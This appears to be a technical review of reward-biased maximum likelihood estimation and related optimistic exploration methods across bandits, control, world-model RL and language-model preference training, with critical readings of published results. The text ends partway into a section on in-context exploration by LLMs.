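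The same reasoning shows why a weight of ln t was too small in the bandit with models H and L. When L is true, each pull of B gives 0.58 nats of evidence against H, so the learner needs about 1.7 ln T pulls of B. With a weight of ln t, RBMLE pulls B only 0.8 ln T times. It would need a weight of 2.13 ln t to pull B often enough.

### Other ways back to an abandoned action

The most direct remedy is to force the learner to explore. Herbert Robbins proposed testing arms on a schedule in 1952. A common modern version is *ε-greedy*, which picks a random arm with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm that looks best. If ε stays at 10% in the bandit with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the learner eventually identifies the better arm but still pulls the worse one in 5% of rounds, so its average reward per round stays 0.01 below the best possible.

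Letting ε shrink like c/t removes this constant loss, because the learner then makes only about c ln T random choices. The chance that the tests point to the wrong arm shrinks like a power of t, with an exponent proportional to c and, roughly, to the square of the reward gap. Regret is logarithmic only if that exponent is at least 1, so how large c must be depends on the gap, which the learner doesn't know.

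*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods, which Lai and Robbins introduced, pull the arm with the highest plausible mean. In a standard version, an arm that has averaged m over n pulls gets the score

m + √(2 ln t / n).

UCB's second term rises slowly while an arm goes unused, so UCB eventually tries every arm again. Suppose the better arm fails on its first pull and the worse arm succeeds on its first. A greedy learner never returns to the better arm, but UCB returns by round 7, even if the worse arm has succeeded every time. UCB needs a bound on the noise or on the range of rewards, but it doesn't need to know the gap between the arms' average rewards.

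In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the learner keeps a probability for each model, draws one model at random according to those probabilities, and takes the action that is best under it. In the bandit with models H and L, a learner that starts with even odds and sees B fail once gives H a probability of 22%. Pulling A doesn't change that probability, so the learner has a 22% chance of choosing B each round and returns to it after 4.5 rounds on average. If B fails four times in a row, the learner returns to it after about 150 rounds on average, whereas RBMLE with a weight of ln t doesn't return to B until about round 43,000.

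Thompson sampling achieves the Lai–Robbins rate when each arm's reward is 0 or 1. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved this in *Thompson Sampling*, after the question had been open for decades. The method needs a prior, and a poor one can make it slow.

### Two forms of optimism

UCB and RBMLE both favor models with high rewards. To compare them, let D(θ) be the amount by which the log-likelihood of θ falls short of the best-fitting model's. UCB chooses the model that solves

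maximize J\*(θ) subject to D(θ) ≤ β(t),

where β(t) sets the size of the confidence set. RBMLE with f(J) = e^J chooses the model that solves

maximize J\*(θ) − D(θ)/α(t).

UCB's rule has the same form as Campi's "bet on the best" principle. RBMLE instead weighs fit against reward, so it chooses a model that fits one nat worse only if that model's predicted reward is at least 1/α higher.

Every model RBMLE chooses is also one that UCB would choose for some confidence set. A model that fitted the data at least as well as RBMLE's choice and had a higher reward would have a higher score, so RBMLE's choice must have the highest reward among all models that fit at least as well. In their work on linear-quadratic control, Mete and colleagues describe RBMLE as the penalized version of UCB's constrained problem.

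In the bandit with models H and L, UCB and RBMLE can be identical. UCB returns to B when L's log-likelihood exceeds H's by at most β, and RBMLE with f(J) = J does so when the difference is at most 0.47α. A weight of α = 2.13 ln t in RBMLE therefore matches a cutoff of β = ln t in UCB.

UCB and RBMLE differ when there are many possible reward values. For a Gaussian arm with variance 1, raising the assumed mean by d after n pulls worsens the fit by nd²/2. A cutoff of ln t therefore allows d up to √(2 ln t/n), which is the UCB bonus above. RBMLE's bonus is α/(2n), as the previous section derived, so it falls much faster as an arm accumulates pulls. At round 10,000, UCB adds 1.36 to an arm with 10 pulls and 0.136 to one with 1,000. With α = 10, RBMLE adds 0.5 and 0.005.

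This difference explains why RBMLE requires knowledge of the gap. Suppose the learner has pulled the best arm so often that its bonus is negligible. UCB stops pulling an arm with gap Δ after about 2 ln t/Δ² pulls, which is the number required by the Lai–Robbins lower bound. RBMLE with α = C ln t stops after C ln t/(2Δ) pulls, which is too few whenever Δ is below 4/C. Therefore, no fixed C can give logarithmic regret in every Gaussian bandit.

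| Method | What brings the learner back | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled or random tests | The schedule | A rate of testing suited to the gap |
| UCB | A confidence bound that widens while an action is unused | The scale of the noise |
| Thompson sampling | The remaining probability that the action is best | A prior and a likelihood |
| RBMLE | A growing bonus for high-reward models | A likelihood and, for a guarantee of logarithmic regret, the gap or an estimate of it |

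### Bandit results

Liu and colleagues proved that RBMLE has logarithmic regret in bandits. They tested it against eleven other methods on ten arms that paid 1 with probabilities from 0.61 to 0.70 and otherwise paid 0. They ran this test 100 times, for 100,000 rounds each. A second test used ten Gaussian arms with means from 0.41 to 0.67.

Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) extended the method to linear bandits in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. Their main test used ten arms with three features each, over 50 runs of 30,000 rounds. The table gives the mean, median and 95th percentile of final regret. Its last row is a form of *information-directed sampling*, which weighs an action's expected loss against the information it provides.

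| Method | Arms that pay 0 or 1 | Gaussian arms | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBMLE | 264 / 191 / 993 | 731 / 263 / 2,158 | 186 / 179 / 275 |
| UCB | 1,810 / 1,816 / 1,997 | 1,412 / 1,396 / 1,725 | 541 / 15 / 3,047 |
| Thompson sampling | 427 / 404 / 648 | 933 / 876 / 1,473 | 1,343 / 1,358 / 1,678 |
| Information-directed sampling | 450 / 135 / 1,248 | 775 / 544 / 1,862 | 1,220 / 45 / 940 |

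RBMLE had the lowest average regret of any method in the first two tests, but its bad runs were worse than Thompson sampling's. The Gaussian results suggest why. Staying on the second-best arm for the whole run would give a regret of 1,000, and staying on the third-best would give 2,000. RBMLE's regret was 1,141 at the 75th percentile and 2,108 at the 90th, so in the worst quarter of runs it probably spent almost all its time on an inferior arm. It would have returned to the best arm eventually, but not within 100,000 rounds.

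The weight in these tests was far smaller than the theorem requires. For Gaussian arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.01, it should be at least 25,600 ln t, or about 295,000 at the end of the run. Liu and colleagues used a version that estimates the gap and caps the weight at (ln t)^1.5 until the cap exceeds the estimated requirement. The cap applied throughout the Gaussian test, so the final weight was about 39.

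Their guarantees are also uninformative at this scale. When the gap is known, the regret bound is about 5.3 million, but pulling the worst arm in every round would give a regret of only 26,000. When the gap is estimated, the bound becomes useful only after more than e^(94 billion) rounds. The good averages are evidence for a much smaller weight over a much shorter period than the theorem covers.

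The run was also too short to show which method has the best long-run rate. For the arms that pay 0 or 1, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 1,400 at 100,000 rounds. RBMLE and Thompson sampling both had far less regret, which can happen when a run is too short for the formula to be accurate.

The linear bandit results show the opposite pattern. RBMLE was rarely the best method in a single run, but it was consistent. Hung and colleagues used the weight from their theorem, α(t) = √t, without tuning it. The theorem bounds regret by order √T log T. Because the weight grows faster, the learner doesn't need to know the gap Δ, but it gives up logarithmic regret. In a bandit with unlinked Gaussian arms, RBMLE with this weight would pull an inferior arm about √T/(2Δ) times, so each such arm would add about √T/2 to the regret, whatever its gap.

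Hung and colleagues' version of UCB multiplied its confidence term by a constant of 1, whereas the theory uses a multiplier that grows. With a constant multiplier, the bonus of an abandoned arm stops rising, so the learner may never try that arm again. This probably explains why the median regret was 15 but the 95th percentile was 3,047. A tuned UCB method beat RBMLE, with a mean regret of 90, but they chose its constant separately for each experiment, and it has no proven regret bound.

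### Markov decision processes

Mete and colleagues proved that, in Markov decision processes, RBMLE's expected regret is at most of order log T. The proof compares the scores of policies. An optimal policy's score stays high because the true model fits the data well. A suboptimal policy's score falls below it once the learner has enough data on each state and action that the policy uses, and the amount needed is proportional to α(t). Since α(t) grows like log t, the learner spends only a logarithmic number of steps on such policies.

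The bias weight in this theorem is a log(t^b |X|²|U|), where |X| and |U| are the numbers of states and actions and b is greater than 2. The constant a must exceed

|X|³|U| / (2 p_min Δ_min),

where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability and Δ_min is the difference in average reward between the best and second-best policies. The learner must be given a lower bound on p_min and a list of impossible transitions. It would also need Δ_min, which it could calculate only if it already knew the system.

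The bound on regret then grows with the fifth power of the number of states. For the machine with two states and two kinds of repair, the bound's leading term after T steps is about 44 million × ln T if the theorem's one free constant takes its largest allowed value. Regret can't exceed T, so this bound is informative only after about a billion steps.

Mete and colleagues used a weight of 10 ln t in their simulations instead. They compared RBMLE with UCRL2, which applies the UCB idea to Markov decision processes, and with TSDE, a version of Thompson sampling. All three methods received the same random transitions, and RBMLE had the lowest regret in each of three test problems. As in the bandit tests, the theorem does not cover the weight that performed well.

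### Linear control and the combined method

For linear-quadratic systems, Mete and colleagues combined the two forms of optimism. Their learner uses the cost-biased rule but considers only models inside UCB's confidence set. The bias has weight α₀√T for a run of T steps. They proved that its regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The penalty contributes to the proof in a simple way. Let V(θ) be the squared error of model θ and J\*(θ) its lowest possible cost. Since the chosen model θ̂ minimizes αJ\*(θ) + V(θ), it satisfies

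J\*(θ̂) − J\*(true model) ≤ [V(true model) − V(θ̂)] / α.

When the true model is in the confidence set, the difference in squared error is at most β, the set's size. The learner's model can therefore overstate the lowest possible cost by at most β/α per step, which adds up to β√T/α₀. The confidence set lets Mete and colleagues reuse an existing UCB analysis for the rest of the regret. They left open whether plain RBMLE has the same bound.

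In simulations, plain RBMLE and the combined method nearly always chose the same model, so the confidence set rarely affected the choice. Mete and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, for 500 steps each time. For a linear model of a drone, average regret was 16,144 for plain RBMLE and 16,135 for the combined method, compared with about 2 × 10¹² for UCB and 10²⁰ for Thompson sampling. Mete and colleagues suspect that UCB and Thompson sampling temporarily made the system unstable. UCB's estimates were on the edge of the confidence set, far from the least-squares estimate, while RBMLE's were usually well inside.

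But a method with random input noise had a regret of 16,164, almost the same as RBMLE's. Across six systems, the noise method was never more than about 2% worse than the combined method and was slightly better in one. All the methods began with 50 steps of a stabilizing controller plus noise, which revealed much about the system. With α₀ = 0.01, RBMLE's weight was only about 0.22. The results are good evidence against choosing the most optimistic model in a wide confidence set, but they hardly test whether a reward bonus explores better than a little input noise.

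### Independent evidence and computing cost

P. R. Kumar, who introduced reward biasing with Becker, coauthored all four of these papers. He and his coauthors used shared random outcomes to make the comparisons fairer, but they also chose the test problems and the settings of the rival methods. Independent comparisons of RBMLE with other methods are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the optimization inside optimistic algorithms as intractable and uses random sampling instead. For the regret bound, it is enough that each draw has some minimum probability of being optimistic. Mete and colleagues acknowledge in *Optimistic World Models* that RBMLE has been hard to compute efficiently, and they propose a version for neural networks, which the next section covers.

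The objection is weaker for simple bandits, where RBMLE computes only one score per arm. In tests by Liu and colleagues with ten arms and rewards of 0 or 1, RBMLE took about six times as long per decision as Thompson sampling, but information-directed sampling took more than a hundred times as long as RBMLE.

### When the informative action is an inferior one

Optimistic learners take an action only if it might be the best one. Suppose the bandit with models H and L had a third action that always gives no reward but shows which model is true. Using it once would lose at most 0.8 in expected reward. RBMLE, UCB and Thompson sampling would never use it, because it isn't the best action under either model. If L were true, RBMLE with a weight of 2.13 ln t would lose about 3.2 over 10,000 rounds by testing B. Feldbaum's ideal learner would use the third action if the run were long enough.

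Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that this weakness can cause arbitrarily large losses, even in a bandit with three arms and two features. In one version of their example, the true weights are 1 and 0, and the noise has variance 1.

| Arm's features | Average reward | Pulls needed to settle the second weight | Regret from those pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | Gives no information about it | 0 |
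| (0, 1) | 0 | 8 ln T | 8 ln T |
| (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 | 20,000 ln T | 200 ln T |

The learner has to establish that the second weight is below 0.5, since otherwise the third arm would be the best. Pulling the second arm does this with the least regret, although each pull loses a full unit of reward. A UCB learner with a cutoff of ln T stops pulling that arm after about 2 ln T pulls, when even its optimistic reward is below 1. It must then get the remaining three quarters of the evidence from the third arm, which makes its regret about 150 ln T instead of 8 ln T. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that bringing the first and third arms closer together makes the ratio between these regrets arbitrarily large, and that Thompson sampling fails for the same reason.

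*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) simulated this kind of example. Standard linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling did much worse than information-directed sampling and the paper's own methods, which also account for how much information each arm provides.

The proof is for confidence sets whose size grows like log T, so it doesn't directly cover RBMLE with a weight of √t. That learner would pull the second arm about √T/2 times, which is eventually more than enough, but those pulls alone would make its regret grow like √T. With a weight of C ln t, it would pull the arm about (C/2) ln t times, which is too few unless C is at least 16. So RBMLE can get the information if its weight happens to be large enough, but it doesn't choose the second arm for that purpose.

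Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that optimism and Thompson sampling are both close to optimal when judged by worst-case regret. They call their own asymptotically optimal strategy "extraordinarily naive", since it discards all its data and switches to UCB if its early estimates prove wrong. Optimism's disadvantage also disappears when arms are unlinked, because pulling an arm is then the only way to learn about it. The disadvantage matters most where a separate measurement is available, such as calibrating an actuator. An engineer would have to schedule that measurement, because a reward bonus doesn't favor a test that yields no reward under any model.

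## Does reward biasing work in deep reinforcement learning and preference training?

Exact RBMLE requires a learner to solve a planning problem for every possible parameter setting, and a neural network has far too many settings for that. Since 2023, several groups have used approximations instead. In game playing and simulated robotics, they adjust the network in small steps toward higher predicted reward. In language-model training, they use a formula that gives the best achievable reward without planning.

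### World models as certainty-equivalent learners

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. DreamerV3 and STORM, two systems from 2023, fit a world model to their stored experience, then train their policy on *imagined trajectories* generated by the model, treating them as real. Mete and colleagues point out in *Optimistic World Models* that this is the loop of a certainty-equivalent learner.

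DreamerV3 and STORM both add a small bonus for keeping the policy random, but Mete and colleagues argue that this randomness is often too weak to find rare rewards. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road, both systems scored zero in every run. A world model trained on data without rewards has no basis for predicting one, so training the policy on its predictions doesn't teach it to cross the road.

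### Tilting the predictions toward reward

Mete and colleagues keep the networks as they are and add one term to the world model's training loss. They start from the RBMLE objective, which for a world model p_φ with parameters φ is α × J(p_φ, π) plus the average log-likelihood per step. Ordinary training already increases the likelihood, so only the gradient of J with respect to φ is new.

The expected return inside the model is a sum over imagined trajectories, each contributing its probability times its return. A change in φ alters only the probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum with one term for each transition. Therefore

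∇J = E[ R × Σ ∇ log p_φ(next state | state, action) ],

where R is the trajectory's return and the sum runs over its transitions. The policy's own action probabilities drop out because they don't depend on φ. In practice, the agent simulates a batch of trajectories and makes each transition more probable in proportion to the return that followed. *Policy gradient* methods treat the probabilities of actions in the same way. Here the method changes the predicted responses of the environment.

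The finished loss has two parts:

−α Σ A × log p_φ(next state | state, action) − η Σ H.

A is the *advantage*, the amount by which the imagined return exceeds what a separate value network predicted. The agent divides it by the typical spread of returns when that spread is greater than 1, so the push isn't much stronger in games with large scores. H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, and the entropy term discourages the world model from predicting a single lucky outcome with near certainty.

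A simplified case shows how this encourages exploration without any estimate of uncertainty. Suppose that 10% of an action's trials led to a good state, which is worth 1 more than the alternative, and that every imagined trajectory includes the action once. If the action makes up a share w of the data, the probability p that maximizes the RBMLE objective satisfies

p − 0.1 = α × p(1 − p) / w.

Suppose α is 0.0001 and the agent has stored 100,000 steps. If it has tried the action 1,000 times, p is 0.101, barely above the observed frequency. If it has tried the action only ten times, p is 0.32. The optimism is greatest for actions with little data, as with the bonus of α/(2n) in a bandit. In a neural network the effect is less precise, because changing one prediction also changes others.

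The gradient has two limitations that the original RBMLE rule does not. RBMLE compares all policies, but the gradient comes only from actions that the current policy takes in imagination, so an action it almost never imagines gets almost no optimistic push. The loss also needs some difference in predicted reward, and in Freeway there is little until the agent has scored a point. O-DreamerV3, the optimistic version of DreamerV3, also scored zero in every run. O-STORM averaged 6.4, but its interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst runs, was zero, so one run in five scored about 32 and the others scored nothing.

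### A constant weight

Mete and colleagues held α constant at 0.0001 for every task. Kumar and Becker's theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because it requires this per-step weight to shrink to zero. Elsewhere, this report measures the weight against the total log-likelihood. On that scale it is 0.0001t, which grows in proportion to time.

In a short run the difference may not matter. In the Atari100K benchmark, an agent takes 100,000 actions, about two hours of play. The weight would end at 10, close to the 11.5 for a weight of ln t. After 40 million steps it would be 4,000, compared with 17.5 for ln t. These figures are only a rough guide, because the agent trains on small batches with rescaled advantages.

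A large constant hurts performance. With α = 0.1, O-DreamerV3 performed poorly on Cartpole Swingup Sparse, where it must swing up and balance a pole. A small η helped, but an η of 0.03 prevented learning. The main tests used 0.000003 for O-DreamerV3 and 0.0003 for O-STORM. Mete and colleagues also tried weights that decay over time, and suggest that a weight that adapts to the agent's experience would work better. They have not proved that the gradient version converges.

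### What lies behind the average score

On Atari100K, O-DreamerV3 had a mean human-normalized score of 152.7%, compared with 97.5% for DreamerV3. On this scale, random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. O-STORM scored 80.7%, compared with 75.9% for STORM. The O-DreamerV3 results average ten runs per game, and the O-STORM results average five.

Recomputing the means game by game gives a much less impressive picture. Two of the 26 games account for almost all of O-DreamerV3's gain.

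| Games | DreamerV3 | O-DreamerV3 | Points added to the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 629% | 1,425% | 30.6 |
| Up N Down | 219% | 817% | 23.0 |
| Average of the other 24 | 70.2% | 72.0% | 1.6 |
| Average of all 26 | 97.5% | 152.7% | 55.2 |

The gain in Krull comes from a few exceptional runs. O-DreamerV3's mean score was twice DreamerV3's, but its median was lower, at 7,215 compared with 8,955. Given the mean and interquartile mean of the ten runs, the two best must have averaged more than 55,000. The gain in Up N Down is more convincing because the median also rose, from 14,185 to 51,325.

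Of the 26 games, the mean score rose in 14, fell in 11 and stayed at zero in Freeway. The median human-normalized score was about 23% for both systems. O-STORM's improvement is even more concentrated in a few games. Krull alone added 5.1 points to its mean, more than the total gain of 4.8, so the average of the other 25 games fell slightly.

Tasks with rare rewards provide better evidence, because exploration should matter most there. In the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robotics tasks, O-DreamerV3 scored 747 on Cartpole Swingup Sparse when it received exact measurements, compared with 664 for DreamerV3, and 796 compared with 752 when it received images. On Acrobot Swingup Sparse, a harder balancing task, it scored 35 compared with 8 using measurements, and 39 compared with 14 using images. These scores are still close to failure, since good control would score in the hundreds.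 Over 40 million samples, O-DreamerV3 earned nearly twice DreamerV3's average return in Private Eye, an Atari game with rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with fewer samples.

The extra loss increased training time on one Atari game from 115 to 138 minutes for DreamerV3, and from 170 to 178 minutes for STORM. That is a reasonable increase for an agent that faces rare rewards, but the Atari scores don't show broad improvement. Both baselines date from 2023, so the results also don't show how much the method would help newer world models.

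### One objective for estimation, planning and exploration

Mete and colleagues present gradient-based reward biasing as a new contribution, but Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, had already used nearly the same gradient. Their method, MEX, chooses before each episode the hypothesis f that maximizes

V_f − η × L(f).

V_f is the highest total reward that any policy could earn in an episode if f were true, and L(f) measures how badly f fits the data so far. The hypothesis f can be a model of the environment or a direct estimate of future rewards, as in Q-learning. For a model, L is the negative log-likelihood, and dividing the objective by η gives the RBMLE rule with f(J) = e^J and a bias weight of 1/η.

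Liu and colleagues distinguish MEX from Kumar and Becker's method, which they describe as estimating the model and choosing the policy separately. They also prove a regret bound for a finite number of episodes. They fix η for a run of K episodes at a value roughly proportional to 1/√K, so the bias weight is constant within a run but larger when the planned run is longer.

The proof splits the regret of each episode into two gaps.

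1. The best possible reward may exceed V_f. Since f had the highest score, this gap is at most η × [L(truth) − L(f)]. A hypothesis that mispredicted earlier data has a larger loss than the truth, so its past errors make the bound smaller, apart from a modest allowance for chance.
2. V_f may exceed the reward that the learner actually earns. This happens when f mispredicts the results of its own policy. Liu and colleagues assume that accuracy on past data limits such errors, to a degree measured by a number called the *generalized eluder coefficient*.

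With the right η, the terms for past errors cancel, and total regret is of order √K. The result covers most of the large decision problems that had theoretical guarantees at the time. UCB methods had similar bounds, but they had to search within a confidence set, which is hard with a neural network.

Liu and colleagues added the reward bonus to two existing systems, TD3, which learns values directly, and MBPO, which trains a model. The tasks included simulated robots that earned a reward only on reaching a target speed or position. Over five runs per task, TD3 failed on many of these tasks, while the version with the bonus did much better. The model-based version also outperformed MBPO. The two differed only in the added gradient, so this comparison, by a group separate from Kumar's, is a fairly clean test of reward biasing.

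The bonus can destabilize training in the version based on TD3, so Liu and colleagues subtracted the value of acting at random from it. The bonus then depends on how much better the policy is than random behavior. Preference training needs a similar correction, but for a more basic reason.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers often train a language model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The language model is a policy π that gives each answer y a probability π(y | x) for a prompt x. People, or another language model, compare two answers and pick the better one. A *reward model* r(x, y) turns these choices into scores. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is

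e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)).

The probability of winning depends only on the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The likelihood of a reward model is the product of these probabilities over all recorded choices, and standard RLHF picks the reward model with the highest likelihood.

The trainer then looks for the policy that maximizes

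J(r, π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The *reference model* π_ref is the language model before this stage of training. The penalty, with strength β, keeps the new policy close to it. The exact solution to this objective gives each answer its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses this formula to write the reward in terms of the policy, so it can fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

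In online training, the language model repeatedly produces answers, receives judgments on them and trains on those judgments. This makes it a certainty-equivalent learner whose actions are its answers. If it seldom writes one kind of answer, it gets few judgments that could show how good that kind is. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail even with only two possible answers. For a small β, there is a reference model for which online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best value for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, with a probability that does not shrink as β does. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

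The proof uses a reference model that gives the better answer a tiny but nonzero probability, so the language model would eventually sample that answer. The failure is temporary in principle, but it can last longer than any realistic training run.

### Why rewards must be centered

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, apply Kumar and Becker's correction to the reward model. Their method, VPO, chooses the r that maximizes

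log-likelihood of the comparisons + α × J\*(r),

where J\*(r) is the highest value of J(r, π) over all policies.

As it stands, this rule has no solution. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer leaves the differences between rewards, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged, but it raises J\* by 100. The learner could keep raising the bonus this way without learning anything. Cen and colleagues therefore allow only reward models whose average reward is zero under a fixed *calibration policy*.

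Centering also makes the bonus easy to compute. For the best policy π_r, the quantity r − β log(π_r/π_ref) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and its average over prompts is J\*(r). The trainer can therefore average it over the calibration policy's answers instead, where the average reward is zero. This gives

J\*(r) = −β × average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the calibration policy's answers.

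The bonus is large when the trained policy gives the calibration policy's answers a low probability. In practice, VPO is DPO with an added term that pushes the trained policy away from those answers, and the trainer never has to plan for different reward models.

Suppose the reference model and the calibration policy both give two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and β is 1. If the rare answer is better by 2, the centered rewards are −0.2 for the common answer and 1.8 for the rare one, and J\* is 0.29. If the common answer is better by 2, the rewards are 0.2 and −1.8, and J\* is 0.11. When the comparisons don't show which answer is better, VPO favors reward estimates that rate the rare answer higher, so the language model writes it more often and gets judgments on it. The calibration policy therefore determines which answers count as novel.

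Cen and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in known features, regret over T rounds grows like √T, the same rate that UCB achieves with directly observed rewards. The bound also contains the factor e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward parameters. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000, so the bound is informative only after more than 20 billion rounds.

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't collect new answers that would expose an optimistic mistake, so Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus to favor reward models with a low J\*. They tested this pessimistic version of VPO on multiple-choice science questions. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's did not.

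### Three similar methods and their results

Two other groups published closely related methods in May 2024. Xie and colleagues add a term to online DPO that lowers the probability of answers drawn from the reference model. Cen and colleagues interpret this method as VPO with a different calibration policy. In *Self-Exploring Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues add an optimism term when fitting the reward model, then rewrite the reward in terms of the policy.

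Xie and colleagues have the most general theory. Their method, XPO, treats an answer as a sequence of word-by-word choices. The bound in its guarantee depends on whether a single distribution of answers could cover everything the candidate policies might write, even if the reference model covers it poorly. This bound doesn't grow exponentially as β shrinks. The guarantee assumes the trainer finds the best policy in each round, but the added term makes this optimization nonconvex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder as β falls.

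XPO also changes how the trainer collects comparisons, taking one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference model. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good answers.

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on small simulated bandits. With a suitable α, it had lower long-run regret than maximum likelihood, but slightly higher regret in the first 100 rounds. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model on a summarization task, using the judgments of a larger one. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's during training, but VPO beat online DPO in direct comparisons. The larger of the two bonuses they tried worked better.

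On public benchmarks, the advantage almost disappeared. Cen and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an automated judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed rival, and its *length-controlled* win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. VPO's best win rate was 22.53%, after the first round. After the third round it was 22.15%, slightly below DPO's 22.19%, which was DPO's best. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, VPO's best score was 7.62 out of 10 and DPO's was 7.55. The starting model's win rate was 8.01%, so nearly all the improvement came from preference training itself rather than the bonus.

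In a preliminary experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched versions of DPO with considerably less preference data. Zhang and colleagues found consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench with Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Teaching material now covers the reward-biased method too. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) has a section on VPO, although Chi is one of VPO's inventors.

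### When a comparison reveals almost nothing

The guarantees for VPO and XPO also depend on the range of possible rewards. XPO's bound on the loss contains the factor e^(2R), where R is that range, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to e^(4R). For R = 5, e^(4R) is about 500 million. Xie and colleagues called such exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

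*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can avoid this exponential scaling by choosing its comparisons better. Win rates level off near 100%, so two answers that both almost always beat a third are hard to tell apart by comparing each with it. Suppose the reference model's answer has a reward of 0, the current policy's has 8, and a better answer has 10. The current answer loses to the reference answer about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the better one loses to it about once in 22,000. Telling them apart this way would take tens of thousands of judgments. The better answer wins 88% of direct comparisons with the current one, so a dozen or so judgments would usually be enough.

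Chen and colleagues therefore object to XPO's use of the reference model for the second answer. Once the policy is far better than the reference model, its answers win nearly every comparison, so it learns little about how to improve. Large reward gaps are common in practice, for example when a question has only one correct answer.

Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes.

1. The bonus depends on the predicted probability of beating a fixed rival policy, not on predicted reward. This probability cannot exceed 1.
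2. Training proceeds in stages, about as many as the reward range R. During each stage the second answer comes from the same rival, and the policy trained in that stage becomes the rival in the next.

Even against a weak rival, each stage produces a policy whose reward is better by at least a constant amount. After about R stages, the rival is close enough to the best policy for comparisons to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows like R⁷, up to logarithmic factors. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while the corresponding factor for XPO, e^(4R), is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, but Chen and colleagues extend it to a broader class.

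They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three rounds of training. The table gives win rates after the third round.

| Method | New prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts, same judge as in training | AlpacaEval 2.0, different judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

SE-POPO is ahead in every column, but when the judge is the same as in training, its lead over DPO is only about one point, which could be due to chance differences between training runs. The lead is four points on the public benchmark, where the judge is different. However, Chen and colleagues write that such benchmarks offer little insight into how well a training method works, because in normal use the people who judge the model during training and afterward would have the same preferences.

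The version Chen and colleagues tested was also simpler than the main one. Computing the full bonus requires fresh answers during training, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the rival's answers. They prove that this simplification makes little difference when β is small. As a side effect, answers from both SE-POPO and XPO were about 4% longer than DPO's, and Chen and colleagues suspect the full bonus would reduce this tendency.

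A separate test supports their explanation of why comparisons stop being useful. They ran iterative DPO, drawing the second answer from either the current policy or the original model. After three rounds, the win rate was 91.2% using the current policy and 89.4% using the original model. With the original model, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds.

These preference experiments used small models, far behind the leading models of late 2026, and each compared only a few rounds of training. They show that adding a reward bonus to a language model's training takes a small change to existing code. The gains over ordinary online DPO are usually small, and the proven advantages apply to cases where the reference model almost never writes the best answer. Popular chat benchmarks may contain few such cases. A harder test would use problems that the starting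 model solves only once in thousands of attempts, where passive exploration would rarely produce a correct answer to learn from.

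## Do language-model agents stop exploring in the same way?

A language model can learn during a single conversation without changing its parameters. Its *context window*, the text it can read at once, holds a description of the task and a record of its past actions and their results. The model uses this text to choose its next action. Because its choices determine which results it sees, it could stop exploring too early, like a greedy learner. But it doesn't explicitly fit a model of its environment or follow a fixed rule for choosing actions, so a similar failure could have a different cause.

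### Counting suffix failures

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, introduced the measures that later studies use. They asked three models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) to press one of five buttons each round. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

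Total reward is a weak measure of exploration over so few rounds. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's, because GPT-4 found the best arm early in some runs and stayed with it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the learner never chooses the best arm after a given round t. They also recorded how often the learner picked the arm with the highest average reward so far. The table shows suffix failures counted from the halfway point. Each GPT-4 row is based on only ten runs.

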